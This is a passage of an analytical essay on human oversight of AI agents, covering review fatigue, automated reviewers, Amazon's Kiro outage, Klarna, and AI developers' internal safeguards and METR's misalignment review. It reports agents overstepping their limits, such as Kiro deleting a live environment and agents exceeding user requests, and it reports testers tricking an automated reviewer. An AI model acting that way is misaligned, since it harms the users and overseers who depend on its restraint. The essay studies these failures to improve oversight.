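There is some independent evidence that people are reluctant to correct AI. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, who were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade when they believed an AI had given it. The managers, by contrast, checked work from an AI tool about as well as work from a human employee. The safest conclusion is that a label may weaken review in some firms.

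The 41% may matter more to a firm than the effect of the label. At that rate, reviewing an invoice would cost $4 and prevent $4.10 of losses. A firm can't assume that a clerk at her own desk does better than a manager rushing through unfamiliar budgets, though she might. *READY or Not* (2026) proposes measuring how often reviewers succeed, or at least stating the assumed rate. It cites an analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

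### A company that doubled its code

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests (accepted code changes). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers until April 2026, when output per developer reached about twice its earlier level.

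By then, the number of proposed changes had roughly tripled but the number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

| Share of proposed changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A review by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Because there were so many more changes, the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The number with a written comment also rose, by around two-thirds, so reviewers were doing more work. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. The official target measured the faster output but none of these shifts in reviewing.

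The share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, stayed roughly flat, falling slightly, which is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But somebody has to notice a fault before anyone reverts it, and people were now reading a smaller share of the code. Developers can also repair a bad change without reverting it. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all changes, and He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes addressed old bugs or new ones. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, which is rough evidence that the extra fixes weren't for new bugs. Code that becomes harder to maintain wouldn't affect any of these figures for some time.

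The missing reviews may also never have caught much, in which case the company was right to let them go. The rate of reverted changes can't show whether that was so or whether faults were slowly building up. Reviewers did scrutinize AI-written code. It drew about 9% more human comments than the same developers' other changes of similar size, and took about 20% longer between first human review and merging.

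He et al. recommend that companies set targets for how much code people review, and how thoroughly, alongside targets for output. They also recommend deciding in advance which changes can go through without human review. This company moved most of its review to automation as the workload grew.

### Approving out of habit

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests and describes "approval fatigue," in which people stop paying close attention. In August 2026, Anthropic put the acceptance rate at 97%.

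A high approval rate, such as the 90% that Ramp reported, doesn't prove that people have stopped checking. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the automated reviewer in OpenAI's Codex approves about 99% of the actions it examines, and boredom can't explain that rate.

A better test is to plant a dangerous request and see who refuses it. Anthropic commissioned one with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real developers, and Anthropic used the result to justify making automated review the default. But low stakes don't easily explain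 why testers refused less often later in a session.

People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants who decided case by case approved 96 of 238 actions that went beyond what the agent should have done. They stopped the other 60% or so, the same share as the careful clerk. Among the first 94 participants, rules that users wrote in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval did. Human approval can therefore be worth having. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say exactly why people did so much better in this one, but the number of requests may be part of the reason.

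Reviewers also need to understand what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with users' files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, including some of the same cases, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

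When reviewers check less, it is hard to tell whether the cause is habit or justified trust. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people reviewing agents' code approved more of it over time and wrote 28% fewer comments. It tentatively attributes the change to habit, on the grounds that reviewers who trusted the agents more would approve more code but inspect it just as closely. But in Aghion and Tirole's model, a sensible superior investigates less as her subordinate becomes better informed, so the drop in comments could also reflect justified trust.

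Deadlines can have the same effect. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approvals as evidence of a preference, because they may come from fatigue or pressure to deliver. Workers may also skimp on checking to save effort, as in Gans's model. *Delegation and Verification under AI*, which models the same problem, adds that workers who differ only slightly in their ability to verify can behave very differently, so a firm can infer little about one reviewer from another's good work.

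### The person nearest the machine

If the clerk approves a payment to a fraudster, her name is on the record. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame can fall on a person who had little control over an automated system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

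One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers mostly blamed human error, though the control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the steam generator tank and the plant's managers had ignored recurring problems with clogged filters.

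In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car's software misidentified her, and the vehicle's built-in automatic braking was off whenever Uber's system was driving. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Video showed the driver glancing down before the crash, so she was not blameless, but she hadn't designed the software or disabled the automatic braking.

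Elish distinguishes a moral crumple zone from ordinary scapegoating because the crumple zone results from how people design and certify the system. US regulators consider an autopilot to be working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed. A firm does something similar if its policy is that the agent only recommends and the clerk decides.

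Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians couldn't have seen the fault, and investigators had already traced it to the manufacturer by the time the story became widely known. Blame may therefore fall more easily on people who had some chance, even a poor one, of noticing the problem, and an approval screen gives the clerk such a chance. Elish chose a few famous accidents and mostly studied how the public assigned blame, so we can't infer from her work how often clerks would be blamed.

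Elish's findings can be reconciled with Wiles's experiment, in which managers shifted responsibility for their own reviews from themselves to the AI. Elish studied what others said after a disaster. A clerk could feel less responsible while approving payments and then get most of the blame when one goes wrong.

The person who signs off on an agent's work deserves blame for a mistake only if she had the means to catch it. Data & Society (2026) lists four requirements for overseeing agents, based on fieldwork in a biology laboratory: adequate knowledge of what the system can do, sufficient observation of its actions, meaningful control and timely intervention. A clerk who has to approve 500 invoices in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each. If she also can't see the agent's logs, she probably lacks at least two of the four.

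### When the review costs more than it saves

By the break-even rule, a clerk who catches 60% of errors is worth paying for, because she prevents $6 of losses per invoice and costs $4. If habit cuts her catch rate to 30%, she prevents only $3 and still costs $4. For 10,000 invoices a month, 100 of them with errors, her checks cost $40,000 and prevent $60,000 of losses at the 60% rate, but only $30,000 at the 30% rate.

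| | Cost of review | Errors missed | Cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review | $40,000 | 40 | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| Weak review | $40,000 | 70 | $70,000 | $110,000 |
| No review | $0 | 100 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

The weak review is the most expensive of the three. The firm may keep it anyway, because anyone who wants to drop it has to tell the risk officer that his control doesn't work and the lawyers that they will lose their named approver. The lawyers might be right to object, since the review could save the firm more in claims than it costs here if a court would accept the clerk's approval as reasonable care.

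The value of the review also depends on why the clerk catches fewer errors. If she has half as long for each invoice, the review costs half as much. It then prevents $3 of losses for $2, so it is still worth keeping, although the firm would gain from hiring a second clerk. If she spends the same time as before but no longer pays attention, the firm pays the full $4 to prevent the same $3 of losses.

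A weak review can also make the agent look better than it is. The clerks used to find 60 errors a month and now find 30. A manager who assumes that they still catch 60% of errors will conclude that the agent makes only 50 a month. She might then drop the review, expecting to lose $50,000 a month, but the agent still makes 100 errors and the firm would lose $100,000. Dropping the review would be a better choice than keeping it in its weak form, but she would never learn that repairing it was better still.

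To test the clerks' review, the firm could add 100 invoices with known errors to their work, with a safeguard so that none gets paid. The review breaks even when clerks catch 40% of errors. If they caught only 30 of the 100, the firm could be fairly confident that their true rate was below 40%, since clerks with a true rate of 40% would catch 30 or fewer only about 2.5% of the time.

### Fewer checks, better checks and automated ones

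Once a firm knows that a check is weak, it can review fewer cases more carefully. Suppose 60 of the month's 100 errors are in the 2,000 invoices with new suppliers or changed bank details. If clerks spend twice as long on each of these invoices, at a cost of $8 each, and catch 80% of the errors, they prevent $48,000 of losses for $16,000. The net gain is $32,000 a month, compared with $20,000 from careful review of everything. The clerks would also come across an error in about one invoice in 33 instead of one in 100, which might help them stay alert.

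The firm would still need to audit a random sample of the other 8,000 invoices, in case the agent started making a new kind of mistake.

A firm can also change what it asks reviewers to decide. Claude Code's users refuse only 3% of requests to run a command, but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. Users do seem to be reading the plans, though they may reject some safe ones because they want the work done differently. With the invoice agent, the manager could approve the rules for paying a new group of suppliers instead of approving each payment.

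Better approval screens might help where individual checks remain. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests telling users whether an action can be undone. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses the risk that several harmless-looking steps can add up to a harmful one. Changing a supplier's bank details and paying that supplier may each be fine, but a clerk who sees the two together has much more reason to call the supplier first.

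Anthropic and OpenAI have mainly turned to automated review. In Anthropic's "auto mode", now the default for many Claude Code users, a reviewing model sees the user's messages and Claude's actions but not Claude's explanations, so those explanations can't influence what it approves. In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands.

OpenAI's reviewer works in a similar way. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed within set limits and needed no approval. The old system would have interrupted the user for the other 720. The automated reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. In four of those seven cases Codex found a safer way to continue, so the user had to step in only for the other three. Trębacz and colleagues say that this satisfied both OpenAI's security teams and the people who wanted to get on with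 their work. This is much the same compromise as the clerk's approval, except that a model gives the approval.

Automated reviewers also make mistakes. An early version of Anthropic's reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user asked. In the cases it missed, it usually identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. OpenAI's testers tricked its reviewer into approving commands it should have stopped. Both companies benefit when customers let agents run for longer, and both chose their own tests. Even so, Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

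If an automated check caught half of the invoice agent's errors at almost no cost, a clerk who caught 60% of the rest would prevent only $3 of losses per invoice, so her $4 review would no longer be worth paying for. Cheap automated review can therefore justify removing even a good human check, provided the errors it misses are no more costly than the ones it catches.

The lawyers would then have no named person for each payment, though they could have one for the agent. Wiles told HRD that every agent should have an owner who answers for its mistakes. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* warns that naming someone on the accountability chart does less than one might think. Naming an owner would do more if that person were the manager who decides which invoices the clerks review, sees how many planted errors they catch, and can lower the agent's payment limit the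 same day.

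## Whether failures make firms withdraw autonomy

A manager who knows how many planted errors her clerks miss can lower the agent's payment limit before anything goes wrong. Most firms probably learn only by losing money. On an optimistic view, that is good enough, because a firm that gives an agent too much authority will lose money, work out why and take some of the authority back. On this view, politics can delay the correction but can't eliminate the losses.

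Failures lead a firm to withdraw an agent's autonomy only if somebody notices the errors, connects them to the decision to let the agent act alone, and tells a person who can reverse that decision. The firm also has to survive long enough to reverse it.

Suppose an accounts payable department saves $40,000 a month by no longer reviewing invoices but loses an extra $60,000 a month to errors. If staff discover half of those losses, trace half of what they discover to the missing review, and report half of that to the finance director, he hears about $7,500 in losses. His decision to drop the review then looks like a good one. The losses he hears about would match the savings only if about 87% of the losses made it through each of the three steps.

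Firms can overlook losses even when they appear on a bill. Udinmwen (2026), in *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain*, reports that a failed deployment of Claude cost Amazon $1.8 million and that nobody noticed for nearly five months. A duplicate payment is harder to spot than a loss like this if the supplier doesn't report it.

A loss is hard to trace when a manager gave the agent a goal and let it choose the method. People Managing People describes an experiment, led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, in which people earned more for reporting higher die rolls. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they could instead set a machine's goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, only 12% to 16% set it to report honestly. The stakes were at most 60 cents, but a manager who tells an agent to clear a backlog of invoices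 can similarly say that she never told it to pay doubtful ones.

Failures can go unreported because reporting them causes trouble. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers, and its advisers had the authority to overrule it. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because it drew attention from higher up.

### Thirteen hours without Cost Explorer

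Amazon is a useful test of the optimistic view because reporters obtained some of its internal documents and the company publicly disputed their reporting. It launched Kiro, a coding agent it also sells to customers, in July 2025. Amazon's leaders set a goal of 80% weekly use among staff, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

In mid-December, engineers at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, let the AI agent Kiro change a system behind Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" the service was running in. The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve the problem without intervening, and called such outages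 "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon replied in February 2026 that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The event affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and no customers inquired about it. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorization by default, but that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. Amazon also denied a report of a second incident at AWS, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that this incident had happened elsewhere in the company.

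Amazon explained why Kiro could delete the environment, and didn't deny that Kiro had deleted it. The company then introduced safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. This seems to fit the optimistic view, since Amazon noticed a small failure, found a cause and added a human check. But The Stack pointed out that Amazon didn't say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access.

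### The outages in March

Amazon's retail site had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March. In one, shoppers couldn't check out or see prices for nearly six hours. Amazon attributed the outage to a faulty software deployment.

The Financial Times saw a briefing note for a meeting about the outages. It described a "trend of incidents" over recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. According to the note, safeguards for new uses of generative AI were not yet fully established. The newspaper also reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, said junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes.

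Amazon disputed this too. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, according to Amazon, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have. The company denied reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It also said that the meeting was a routine weekly review and that the Financial Times had already corrected some of its claims.

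Other reports describe a broader, temporary tightening. NDTV, relaying Business Insider, reported a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 systems that can directly affect customers. Treadwell wrote that it would bring "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the retail business. Extra checks on every change to those systems would also slow AI-assisted changes, even if the checks weren't specific to AI tools. That could explain part of the difference between the two accounts, but not the reported sign-off rule, which was specifically about AI. Perhaps Amazon never put that rule into effect or didn't regard it as new.

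Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that somebody deleted the reference to generative AI from the document before the meeting. The Financial Times had seen both versions. Whoever deleted it may have been protecting the company's AI program. But if only one incident involved AI, "trend" was an exaggeration and the deletion was right. Either way, the people at the meeting had less reason to discuss whether the company was delegating too much.

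### "User error" and "AI error"

The Cost Explorer interruption probably wouldn't have happened without both a role with too much access and an agent that chose to delete things, so both labels are partly true. Several engineers offered a third explanation, telling the Financial Times that their units faced more urgent incidents each day because of job cuts. Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 the following January. It disputes that the cuts caused more outages.

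| Explanation | Obvious remedy | Who has to change something |
|---|---|---|
| User error | Narrower access rights, training | The engineer and whoever manages access |
| AI error | Less autonomy for the agent, or a better agent | Kiro's developers and the executives promoting it |
| Too few people | More staff or slower releases | Senior executives and finance |

Choosing among these explanations is political because each one puts the blame on a different department. If the cause is user error, nobody has to reconsider the 80% goal, and customers have no new reason to worry about buying Kiro. But an engineer who resents the usage target or fears another round of layoffs would rather blame the agent or the earlier cuts than a colleague's permissions.

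AWS told The Stack that the incident was "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue." This distinction is mistaken, because access rights are one of the main ways a firm grants autonomy. An agent using a role with overly broad permissions has more autonomy than anyone meant to give it.

Amazon's remedy may still be the right one, even if the agent was partly at fault. Suppose an agent with broad access does something destructive in one of every 10,000 tasks, an engineer does so in one of every 100,000, and each destructive action causes an outage costing $500,000. Over 50,000 tasks a year, the agent would cause five outages costing $2.5 million, while engineers would cause one every two years. If narrower access blocked 90% of the agent's destructive actions, the agent would be as safe as an engineer with the old access, and the company wouldn't need to settle who was at fault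 for the first outage.

But Amazon's argument that a person could have made the same mistake leaves out how often a person and an agent would each make it. In this example, the agent is ten times as likely to make the mistake, which is a good reason to give it narrower access than an engineer. If the company recorded every outage as user error, it would not find this difference.

### Tighter in one place, looser in another

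The 90-day reset would have run out in June. Late that month, Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, argued publicly that human approval isn't necessarily the gold standard. He said that people repeatedly asked to approve agents' actions do a good job at first, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job."

Hembree (2026) reports in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* that Brandwine prefers "accountability end to end". Each agent has its own identity, so the logs show that it acted on an employee's behalf, and the employee answers for the result. Automated limits and narrow permissions replace human approval of each step. Brandwine also described agents that were asked to upgrade a database and became fixated on deleting and recreating it. Explaining to the agent why this would cause an outage worked much better than just forbidding it. A firm can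 therefore respond to a failure by changing how the agent behaves, without reducing its authority.

Hembree notes that Amazon has a commercial interest in this argument, since it sells agent services and customers can run far more agents if no one has to approve each action. The argument may still be right, and it fits Anthropic's test, in which paid testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. But Amazon drew a different lesson in February, when it added mandatory peer review.

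By November, Amazon had released AWS Emulator, a product that no person had reviewed line by line. It imitates Amazon's cloud services so that developers can test software on their own computers. Thousands of agents wrote it, and Goldberg (2026) says in *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* that his team neither wrote nor reviewed any of the code.

For the first version, Goldberg had an agent write tests, correct them until they passed against the real AWS, and then build an imitation that passed the same tests. He had a usable prototype after a weekend, but says making it good enough for customers took serious engineering, mostly on the limits around the agents. The agents' work was unusually easy to check. A mistake in the emulator also mainly confuses a developer running a test, whereas a wrong change to the checkout page can stop sales for six hours.

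Amazon seems to have tightened control where failures do a lot of damage and loosened it where they do little, as the break-even rule would recommend. It is hard to attribute this to the outages, because Amazon might have built the emulator in the same way if Kiro had never deleted anything. But the order of events is evidence against a simple version of the optimistic view, in which a firm becomes more cautious in general after a failure.

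Amazon also changed how it encouraged employees to use AI. It dropped an internal ranking of Kiro users after some of them set agents to work on pointless tasks to raise their scores, according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*. These tasks drove up Amazon's cloud costs, which gave the company an obvious reason to discourage them. In October, a memo to Amazon's engineers called measures such as AI adoption "deeply flawed" but said they correlated well with the results that matter (Terkowitz, 2026, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*).

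### Klarna hires people again

Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, is often cited as a firm that relied too heavily on AI and then reversed course. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time employees. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

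The conditions for correcting mistakes were better than in accounts payable. A customer notices a bad answer immediately, knows it came from the assistant, and can complain or leave. Also, no single bad answer could put the company out of business.

But Klarna added people without scaling back the assistant. By November 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 employees. It gave up the idea that AI could be the only option for customers whose problems the assistant couldn't solve. That is a real correction, though smaller than the headlines suggested. The first announcement also promoted Klarna as efficient and the second as caring, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public in 2025.

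A year later, Klarna was giving AI more to do. Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026), a press release of November 17, announced that a waitlist was open for an assistant that finds a product, compares prices and buys it for the customer. On the same day, PYMNTS's *Klarna Tests Agentic Commerce as Card Volume Jumps 111%* (2026) covered the company's tests of this kind of shopping. The new assistant can do more harm than the old one, because spending a customer's money on a bad purchase is worse than wasting their time with a bad answer about a refund. The customer doesn't pay until the item arrives, which gives them some time to spot a mistake.

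### How NASA got used to damaged seals

A firm may also learn from small failures that failures are nothing to worry about. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, is the best-known account of how this happens.

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets. Vaughan concluded that managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, although a common explanation was that they had knowingly risked the crew's lives under pressure to keep to the schedule.

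The shuttle's designers assumed that gas would not damage the O-rings. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, it burned about a twentieth of an inch off one of them. Engineers investigated, and later tests suggested that a ring could lose nearly twice that much and still seal. They judged the risk acceptable, and the shuttle kept flying. More damage followed, sometimes of new kinds, and each time the engineers compared it with what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance".

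The night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting for warmer weather. They suspected that cold made the seals less reliable but couldn't prove it to the standard NASA expected, and their managers overruled them. After years of flights with damaged seals, the engineers had to show that flying was unsafe, and no one had to show that it was safe.

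The same could happen with an invoice agent. It pays a supplier twice, the supplier returns the money, and the manager lists duplicate payments as a known, recoverable problem. A few months later it sends a payment to an old bank account, the bank returns the money, and she lists that as recoverable too. Each decision is reasonable, but after a year the department tolerates mistakes that would have ended the project in its first month. Unlike the firm in the earlier example of a rare $600,000 fraud, which had no warning, this firm dismisses several warnings.

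Brandwine also uses Vaughan's phrase, "normalization of deviance," but his example of hospital staff who stop responding to alarms after too many false ones is closer to fatigue. NASA's engineers paid attention to each damaged seal but came to accept more damage as normal. Making reviewers more alert wouldn't solve that problem. It might help more to write down, before the agent starts, which mistakes will lower the agent's limit, and to have someone who didn't approve the last exception judge the next one.

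Amazon says it reviews incidents whether or not they affect customers. This is a good habit because small failures let a firm learn while the harm is still small. But NASA also reviewed its small failures and still had serious accidents.

Vaughan's argument is a limited guide to agents. Challenger's last flight was only the 25th shuttle mission, so engineers had very little data. An agent that pays 500 invoices a day passes that number within half an hour, and the firm can measure its error rate instead of arguing over each case. Vaughan also chose a case that ended in disaster. Organizations tolerate plenty of faults that never lead to one, and we can't learn how many from her study.

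### Whether firms delegate faster than they can supervise

Amazon and Klarna are large and attract a lot of press, so they may not be typical. Surveys cover more firms, but most are run by organizations that sell products or services related to the results. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) summarizes the first two studies below, and People Managing People reports the third, which Deloitte ran with Oxford Economics.

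| Study | What the company behind it sells | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Relic, 200 engineering leaders | Software for monitoring systems | Leaders' reports | 78% report more production incidents traceable to AI-written code |
| Faros AI, 22,000 developers | Software for analyzing engineering work | Records of what developers did | Code changes merged with no review rose 31.3% |
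| Deloitte, more than 9,000 business and HR leaders | Consulting | Leaders' self-assessment | 64% call AI and decision-making very important to success, and 5% think they lead on it |

The Deloitte result is the weakest evidence about oversight. A company can have excellent controls without considering itself a leader, and a consulting firm benefits if executives feel behind. New Relic's 78% is more relevant, but more incidents don't necessarily mean worse supervision. A company that ships twice as much code at the same failure rate will have twice as many incidents. In the same survey, 94% of leaders rated AI-written code as better than human-written code at the time of review. If the leaders are right about both incidents and code quality, either reviewers can't see the faults or there is a lot more code.

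Faros AI's figure is the best of the three because it measures whether people used a control. A survey would record a policy of reviewing every change whether or not people followed it. Faros AI's figure also fits what He and colleagues found at the company that doubled its output. But paddo points out that neither New Relic nor Faros AI matched individual changes with later failures, so their data can't show that skipping review caused any of the incidents.

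Delegation is growing very fast in software. In June, Guillermo Rauch, who runs the hosting company Vercel, said that coding agents triggered more than half of its roughly six million deployments a day, up from under 3% six months earlier. Many of these deployments are previews that customers never see. But if a firm's agents made 16 times as many live changes, the firm would have to notice a bad one 16 times faster to keep the number of changes made in the meantime from growing.

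Firms could measure their own oversight fairly easily. People Managing People suggests choosing three kinds of important decision, counting how often a person overruled the AI in the past six months, and checking what happened to that person afterwards. If nobody overruled the AI, usually either the system is remarkably good or people lack real authority to overrule it. An audit in Spain found that police accepted an algorithm's rating of the risk of repeated domestic violence 95% of the time, which is as hard to interpret as the 90% acceptance rate for Ramp's recommendations. Recording how long each mistake went unnoticed and how long it took to undo would also help.

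On this evidence, human review has fallen behind delegation in software development. Oversight as a whole may not have, because automated tests and quick reversals can replace some of the review. A bad change that nobody read may not matter much if the company can undo it within a minute. According to paddo, bad settings, data and automation triggered the worst outages of the past year, rather than the kind of code changes people review. Amazon blamed a bug in ordinary automation software for AWS's 15-hour outage in October 2025, which did far more damage than Kiro did in December.

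Hardly any of these studies measure controls for work outside software, where mistakes are often harder to reverse. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, told investors in February that the company was deploying agents to pay and reconcile invoices. Alphabet needs the recipient's cooperation to recover a payment, whereas it can restore an earlier version of a program on its own.

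## Whether AI developers restrain their own agents

Alphabet, which is deploying agents to pay its own invoices, also develops AI models through Google. Developers such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic usually use their strongest agents internally before selling them, so they depend on those agents before outsiders have had much chance to find faults. Developers' staff know far more about the risks than an accounts-payable manager does. But developers also gain more from delegation, because an agent that speeds up AI research, unlike one that pays invoices, helps them build a better agent.

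AI developers understand the risks of agents better than other firms do, which could make them the most careful. But they also have much to gain from giving agents autonomy, and if those gains matter more to them than the risks, they may be among the least careful.

### How much research developers hand over

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that AI models now write most of the code at major AI companies. Developers also delegate much larger projects to agents. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) describes how one researcher directed dozens of agents that wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. If 36 agents worked around the clock and the researcher worked ten hours a day, the researcher had about 42 seconds for each hour of an agent's work.

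People could trust the proof without reading all of it, because a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. Most decisions in AI research have no such checker. A change to how a company trains its next model can pass every test and still turn out months later to be a mistake.

The best outside estimate of what developers gain comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is rough, and METR wouldn't be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate falls to 1.4 times when the comparison includes other developers' models, according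 to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, if Anthropic stopped using AI for research, it would improve its models 1.2 times as fast as before the acceleration, instead of twice as fast. That would be a 40% drop from its current speed, and few finance directors would face a comparable loss from giving up an invoice agent.

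The cost of delay also raises the break-even point for review. Suppose a researcher's review of an agent's change to the training code costs $20 of her time, the agent makes a harmful mistake in 1% of changes, and she catches 60% of those mistakes. The review is worth keeping if a mistake costs more than about $3,333. If waiting for her also holds up research worth $80, a mistake has to cost more than about $16,667 to justify the review. If people outside the company would then bear 90% of the harm, the company gains from the review only when the total harm exceeds about $166,667.

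### Who inside a developer can refuse

Security staff can limit which systems an agent can access, and a safety team can test a model before colleagues use it. Executives can postpone a training run or keep staff from using a model, and a board can replace the executives.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers review before internal deployment, monitoring of how staff use the models, reviews of code changes, isolated environments for agents and automated blocks on some actions. Anthropic included Claude's review of the risk assessment, which might catch errors but is hardly independent. The report also discloses an instance of unmonitored agents with unrestricted permissions and access to sensitive resources, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The controls have therefore not covered every agent, though Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing the gap.

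Anthropic's written rules have become less strict in at least one respect. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, has pointed out that the third version of its main safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't show that the risk was acceptable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays this and another of Calvin's criticisms, that a separate "frontier compliance framework" contains nothing binding on internal deployment. Amodei defended both documents as giving the company the flexibility it needs.

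Flexibility is useful when a rule turns out to be badly written, as rules about a technology this new often will. But it also makes it harder for a safety researcher to refuse, just as looser guidance from regulators makes it harder for a bank's risk officer.

Anthropic's executives have used their authority to slow the company's own AI work. The company postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, for its next one by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). These are substantial delays for a company whose research is moving at twice its old pace. But the executives were free to decide against them, and they remain free to do so next time.

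### METR's review of the risk report

In the August report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. A model is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developer didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had been low in July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

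They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The argument that agents earn authority by becoming more reliable doesn't carry over to a developer's research agent, which can do more damage as it improves. When an invoice agent improves, its error rate falls while the largest payment it can lose stays the same, so the firm can reasonably raise its limit. But suppose a new research model is half as likely as the old one to do something harmful and could cause three times as much harm. The expected loss rises by 50%, yet a company that looked only at the error rate would give the new model more authority.

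Limited capability also becomes less reassuring with each stronger model, so to keep the risk low the company has to improve its safeguards at least as fast as its models. Anthropic has since moved more people into security and monitoring, and it found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That addresses part of the problem, but better security doesn't show whether a model is misaligned.

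METR's October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and its feedback didn't change their conclusions. Anthropic could have blocked the review if it had wanted a flattering one, though the veto might still have made the reviewers word it more carefully.

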